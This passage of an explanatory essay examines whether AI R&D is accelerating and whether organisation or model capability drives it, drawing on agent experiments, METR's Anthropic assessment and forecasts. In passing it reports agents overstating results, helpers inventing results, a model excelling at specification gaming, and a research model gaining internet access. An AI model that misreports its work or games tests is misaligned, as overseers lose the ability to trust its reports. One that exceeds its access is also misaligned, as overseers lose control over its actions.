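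In a second experiment, on training, Junsol Kim and colleagues first showed small models worked solutions to the same problems, written either as conversations or as monologues, and then rewarded the models for solving puzzles correctly. After 40 rounds of practice, one model answered correctly about 38% of the time if it had started with conversations and 28% if it had started with monologues. For another model, the figures after 150 rounds were 40% and 18%. But the first model eventually did just as well without either kind of preparation, and developed questioning and disagreement on its own, so the conversations sped up its learning without raising its final accuracy.

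These experiments give fairly good evidence that a conversational style helps small models solve puzzles. They give little evidence about how to organise a laboratory, because any debate takes place inside the model. Copying the model also copies the debate, so the debate is part of the model's technical capability.

### Agents that try to do AI research

Financial analysis and arithmetic puzzles are very different from inventing a better AI system, but Epoch AI has tested agents on something closer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved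 15% of the human method's improvement, and the one using Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' reports overstated their results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a broader task. They took the main questions from two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, which could delegate work to other agents. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running models, and extra computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the resulting papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

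The agents did all the engineering without human help, including surveying earlier research, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and spent the rest of its time writing a paper arguing that nothing would work.

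Both tests are small. Owen and Bye compared the agents with a single human invention. Claude Fable 5's low score may be partly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. The reviewers in the other test knew that an AI system had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The results may also soon be out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

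### Weak coordination or weak judgement

Better coordination software might soon fix the problem if the agents failed because they worked together badly. But if they could not tell a promising idea from a poor one, adding more agents with the same weakness might only produce more poor papers.

Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were limited by their judgement. Neither was short of resources, since both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Delegation mostly worked. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught all of them. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that coordinates several agents. That system found better data, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days, again ran experiments that were too small, and made no original contribution.

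However, one of the failures looks like a fault of organisation. AI reviewers read the drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims, but neither started again. The reviewers had no power to make the agents deal with the flaws. A lead agent with the authority to stop a failing project might have helped.

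Nobody has tried that remedy on these projects, and it would work only if the lead agent could recognise a failing project. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers may have lacked this ability, because they might also have rejected good papers. A lead agent would also need a better idea to pursue next. After some early failures, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign how the agents worked, but its changes did not address the main problems. For now, improving the models' judgement looks more important than reorganising how they work together, which supports the view that capability comes first.

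### Growing populations of agents on one problem

None of these experiments shows how the pace of research changes when a company goes from ten AI researchers to ten thousand. Trammell has proposed a test that could measure this, in which growing populations of agents work on one problem for a fixed period. He gives the example of making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train.

The problem is convenient because people already compete to train that model to a set standard as quickly as possible. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, contestants have set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, an average reduction of about 4% per record. One new method, Muon, cut the time by 21%. AI systems helped with four recent improvements.

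A test that compares groups of different sizes has to separate two causes of diminishing returns. If a thousand agents get only slightly further than a hundred, the extra agents may have repeated each other's work, or the larger group may have reached a point where improvements are harder to find. One solution is to start every group from the same program and measure how long each takes to reach the same target, so that the problem is equally hard for all of them.

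The table shows possible results if one agent needs 1,000 hours. The first two columns of results use different values of the duplication exponent, λ. In the last column, λ is 0.7 but the agents cannot use more than a hundred researchers at once.

| Agents | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7, with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 200 hours | 398 hours | 200 hours |
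| 100 | 40 hours | 158 hours | 40 hours |
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 63 hours | 40 hours |

Researchers could not distinguish the first column from the last by testing only up to a hundred agents, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company with a million.

The researchers would also have to decide how much compute to give the agents for their experiments. If a thousand agents share the chips that ten agents used, they may spend most of their time waiting, and the test will measure a shortage of compute instead of poor coordination. Running the test once with a fixed total number of chips and once with a fixed number per agent would separate the two effects.

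Cheating could also distort the results. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in which three AI models each tried to speed up the training of an image-recognition program. As the title indicates, the model that did best was also outstanding at "specification gaming", which means following the letter of the rules but not their purpose. A larger population has more chances to find a loophole, so it might appear more productive than it is.

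Nobody seems to have published the full test. Kirgis and colleagues list two experiments that come close. In one, the AI company Prime Intellect used agents to run a large automated search for faster ways to train NanoGPT, and the agents beat the human baseline. In the other, agents worked in parallel on using a weaker model to train a stronger one. These experiments show that agents can make progress on a problem with a clear score, but not how the rate of progress changes with the number of agents. Yubin Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents, but only up to nine and not on a research problem.

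### What the results would mean for each claim

The strong claim would gain support if populations of the same size progressed at the same rate however they were organised. Testing this would require comparing several arrangements at each size, including deliberately poor ones. The results from the planning tasks make equal rates unlikely, at least for work with many steps that must happen in order.

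If some arrangements did much better than others, that would be evidence against the strong claim on when an explosion happens. It would also be evidence against the claim on whether one happens if good coordination raised λ above the difficulty exponent, β, and poor coordination left it below. A test on one small model could not settle whether one happens, because β might be different for the most advanced systems.

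The weak claim could be true even if some arrangements worked much better than others. If it is true, two companies with the same models, chips and coordination software would progress at the same rate. To test this, researchers would have to give identical systems to several organisations and let each decide which projects to approve, how to share out the chips and when to overrule the agents. If the organisations progressed at very different speeds, the weak claim would be false for as long as people kept making those decisions.

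## What AI companies report and what forecasters conclude

Nobody has given identical AI systems to several organisations to see how fast each one progresses. The closest test is the competition between the leading AI companies, which use similar methods and large amounts of compute but run their research separately. It is a poor experiment because nobody controls it, but it involves the research that could lead to an intelligence explosion.

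### Three companies with similar results

In November 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close in capability. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gap represented only about four months of progress.

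Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, also found the three companies close together. On 28 October it put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index. Three weeks later it ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

These companies have different structures. Google DeepMind is part of a very large company that designs its own AI chips and earns most of its money from advertising. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory and became a business controlled by a foundation. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The lead passes from one company to another within weeks, whereas one should be years ahead by now if these differences had a large effect on the pace of research. This supports the view that the organisation of any single company has little effect on when an intelligence explosion happens.

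However, the companies do not progress independently. All three build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. Suppose good organisation lets one company make discoveries twice as fast as its rivals, but the rivals learn about each one four months later. The company will never be more than about four months ahead, even though its organisation has sped up the whole field. A small gap between companies can therefore mean that organisation makes little difference, or that its benefits spread quickly.

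Companies with similar amounts of compute can also differ in how well they use it. A badly run company with rich owners can make up for wasted experiments by buying more chips. A fair comparison would measure how much progress each company makes with the same compute and staff, but companies do not publish the figures needed for this.

The comparison is also drawn from companies that succeeded. Meta has spent enormous sums on AI, yet Artificial Analysis gave its Muse Wonder model a score of 44 in autumn 2026, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score was not for Meta's strongest version, Muse Wonder Full. Including Meta weakens the case that money and published methods are enough.

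The three leading companies may differ less in how they do research than in who owns them. All three put much of their compute into a few large models and keep their most valuable methods secret. If these practices slow the whole field, comparing the companies with each other will not show it.

### Two reorganisations

Comparing one company before and after a reorganisation avoids some of these problems. Until 2023 Google had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which developed separate language models. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made Google look slow, and in April 2023 it merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind. The merged laboratory released its first Gemini model that December. By October 2026 a Gemini model ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index.

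The growth models would predict this when two groups stop duplicating each other's work and pool their compute. But Google also spent far more on AI after 2022 and made it the whole company's priority, so it might have caught up without the merger.

Meta reorganised in mid-2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers. It put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, hired the head of the data company Scale AI to lead it, and offered researchers at rival companies very large sums to join. More than a year later, Muse Wonder still scored well below the leaders.

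Meta has had less time than Google, so the two results are not directly comparable. Google also already had two of the world's strongest AI research groups to merge, while Meta had to recruit many of the people it wanted. The contrast suggests that a reorganisation helps most when a company already has the necessary knowledge and is wasting some of it. This is only a plausible interpretation, because there are just two cases and spending changed greatly in both.

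### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, exceeded this trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

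Google DeepMind, a leading developer, was therefore crediting organisation with part of an unusually large advance. This is weak evidence against the strong claim, because the company did not separate the effect of organisation from that of compute, and managers have an incentive to judge their own reorganisations favourably.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview the following month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term to mean AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

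Both accounts could be true. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing work done after the October figures, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. AI could also be supplying the extra effort that each new advance requires. It would then be a major factor in recent progress, as Kavukcuoglu said, but the company would still see no acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

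The best evidence of an actual acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and model scores, including those of unreleased models. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

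METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clearly defined goals. METR would not have been surprised by a true multiple near 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples between 1.1 and 2.9.

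When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, which would make other companies' scores a worse guide to real progress.

The results also depend on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

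METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, and everything else would have added about 0.2. Better management could account for some of that 0.2. It could also account for some of the increase attributed to AI, because a company has to reorganise its work to make good use of thousands of agents.

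Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers progress faster. That is a sensible reason for a company to keep secrets. If Anthropic is right, it also means that the field would move faster if developers shared what they knew.

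Anthropic had been more cautious in August. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

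### What twice the pace implies about researchers

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it and on how efficiently the training uses that compute. Researchers improve only the efficiency. If the two had contributed equally to past progress, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates between two and three times.
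2. Improving efficiency takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour, because the square root of nine is three. Doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the total is tenfold.

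The estimate is very uncertain. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is lower than assumed, far more labour could be required, or no amount would be enough. But Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the company's internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure.

Cotra stresses that making each researcher ten times as fast is different from giving each one a team of ten, because a faster researcher has no extra people to coordinate with. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

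If she is right, a larger human workforce would not have had the same effect, however it was organised, which is good evidence that technical capability matters more than the number of researchers. But it does not show that companies with the same AI models would all progress at the same speed.

Self-reports are a weak check on the calculation, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the wording could have influenced the answers, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

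### How much of the research AI does

Companies also measure how much of the work AI does, though they all measure it differently. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected their published figures:

| Measure | Company | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to the company's software that AI wrote | Anthropic | More than 90% |
| Research and development in which AI does large parts under close direction, or more | Anthropic | More than 90% |
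| Research and development that AI leads | Anthropic | 26% |
| Agents at work on research and engineering at any one time | Anthropic | About 30,000 |
| Days of agent work for each day of human work in research | OpenAI | 5.7 |

These figures clearly show that AI does a large part of the work, but they do not show how much faster the research goes. An agent may achieve more or less in a working day than a person does. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa about the rise in Anthropic's code output, one commenter said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

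The same discussion included an opposing argument. If programmers spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding can only double the amount of code they produce. A company whose code output much more than doubles must either have sped up some of the other work too or be writing code it would not have bothered with before. The second possibility is hard to rule out because code now takes so little effort to write.

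In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that no single measure is enough. They recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to computing instead of people. OpenAI has begun to publish some measures of this kind in *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers where its researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how its models score on an internal version of the Epoch index. The paper describes coding agents' performance as uneven.

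People still make most of the important decisions at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues divide the transfer of research to AI into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. Companies have given AI the largest role in doing the work and the smallest in deciding what to do. Senior staff set the direction of research and approve expensive training runs and releases.

The agents therefore spend a lot of time waiting. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person to respond. If people answered immediately, a typical session could finish in as little as a fifth of the time. Research would speed up by less, because a person can run several sessions at once and an idle agent does not hold up the others. But two companies with the same model could progress at different speeds because one answered its agents' questions more quickly,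 or trusted them to continue without asking. As long as agents have to wait for people, this is evidence against the weak claim.

Competition gives companies a reason to stop making AI systems wait for people. That reason grows stronger as the other steps in research get faster, because waiting then takes up a larger share of the total time (Amdahl's law). Pistillo and colleagues report that some companies expect to hand over the whole research process to AI in 2027 or 2028.

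If people were removed from research, the way they are organised would matter less for its speed but more for control over it. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that a company with very few human researchers could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people, with little to restrain them.

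### How the AI Futures Project makes its forecasts

Forecasters have to combine these measures with assumptions about what will limit progress next. The best-known attempt is by the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the model behind the group's later forecasts. Because research consists largely of experiments, the model attributes progress to how many experiments a company can run and how well it chooses them.

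AI agents can write the code for more experiments, but each experiment also needs chips, so faster coding eventually stops increasing the number that can be run. Choosing experiments well depends on judgement, which the group calls research taste.

Suppose a company runs 100 experiments a month and five of them lead to improvements. Automated coding might let it raise that to 150 before it runs out of chips, giving 7.5 improvements. If AI with better judgement then doubled the success rate, the same 150 experiments would give 15. The improvements make later models better at both coding and judgement, which completes the feedback loop.

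The model does not represent management separately. A well-run company might choose better experiments or waste fewer chips, but the model would count these gains as better research taste or more experiments. It can therefore forecast the date of an intelligence explosion without showing how much that date depends on organisation.

The forecast needs an estimate of when AI will be able to take over coding, which the group first based on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that this had a serious weakness, because nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to take over coding. In August they switched to a method they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They take the speed-up, subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If AI made programmers three times as fast, the remainder would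 be 2, and the next two doublings would make them five and then nine times as fast.

### What changed in November 2026

METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. This surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the version of their model with the most aggressive assumptions had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then.

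Their forecasts became much earlier as a result. They define a "superhuman AI researcher" as one good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than anyone else in the group, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November everyone who worked on the update thought it would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

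The group used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
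| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The estimates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but they are less independent than they look, because most depend on data from Anthropic and the earliest assumes METR's estimate is correct. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

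A result that is very unlikely under a model can also mean that the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly treat the result as evidence of a fault in their model, though they were still unsure what the fault was. The redacted evidence may justify their confidence in METR, but readers cannot judge whether it does.

AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put fully automated coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group was right to revise its forecasts as evidence arrived, but a forecast that moves by years after one new measurement could move again after the next.

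### The case for slower progress

Several people who follow the subject closely expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the scenario's numerical predictions and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the events of the scenario's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow.

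Others changed their forecasts in November but still expect a later date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel is one of them and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

One can reasonably argue for the later dates. METR measured tasks with clear answers, but choosing a research direction has no clear answer. When agents in Epoch AI's test tried to invent a training method, they recovered only a small part of the human method's gain. Google DeepMind had just reported steady progress despite its heavy use of AI. The 1.4 figure for all developers may also be a better guide to the field than one company's 1.9.

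The choice between those figures makes a large difference. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher is three years away at the historical pace. If the current pace stays constant, it would arrive in about 26 months at 1.4 times the historical pace, 19 months at 1.9 times and 12 months at 3 times. It would arrive sooner if AI keeps speeding up its own development, and later if compute or good ideas run short.

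*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. That makes a long delay from purely technical causes less likely than it seemed in the summer. The argument for slower progress is now a better reason to think the acceleration might be smaller than reported than to think it will stop.

### OpenAI's pause

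Lifland and colleagues give their dates on the condition that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. Whether that condition holds depends on decisions by companies and governments, not on technical capability alone.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its leading models without live internet access and requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards.

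During the September pause, OpenAI had the same chips, programs and trained models as before, but it made less progress because people decided not to use them. This is a clear, though brief, exception to the weak claim.

The pause did not visibly change OpenAI's position. Scores on the Epoch index have historically risen by about 14 points a year, so eleven days of progress is about 0.4 points, far too little to notice. Seven weeks after the pause ended, GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with the best model. A company can therefore stop for a short time without losing much, but this is no evidence that it could stop for a year. It is also unclear how much the new reviews will slow OpenAI down.

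### Proposed bans and the argument from competition

Current events support part of Vinge's argument that competition would defeat any ban. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Such a call makes sense if a company fears both the technology and losing to its rivals, because a company that feared only the technology could slow down alone.

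Proposed laws are meant to solve this problem by applying to every company in a country. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) explains that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the next Congress.

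Such a law would remove competition between American companies but not competition from abroad. Lifland and colleagues want a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement. They warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the trained model.

The possibility of theft weakens Vinge's argument in one respect. If American companies paused, rivals that rely partly on copying them would have to make more of the discoveries themselves, and the delay could be longer than their present lag.

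A ban is also more practical now than when Vinge wrote, because the most advanced models need huge data centres, which a government can find far more easily than a few programmers with ordinary computers. But a ban that covered large training runs and still allowed research on algorithms would become harder to enforce over time. At the recent rate of improvement, a model that needs a giant data centre today would need about a ninth as much compute in two years.

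Governments could also slow progress without a ban. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, with independent auditors checking the reports. Reporting would not slow progress by itself, but governments need this information to decide when to act, and companies currently keep much of it internal.

OpenAI's decision came from inside a laboratory, and directing researchers to stop is part of organising research, so it is hard to dismiss such bans as mere politics, as a defender of the strong claim could try to do. A national law does the same thing to every laboratory in a country. The effect of such laws on timing would depend on how many countries agreed to them and how long they kept to the agreement. Only a permanent, worldwide ban would prevent an intelligence explosion that was otherwise possible,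 and no government has yet adopted even a temporary ban.
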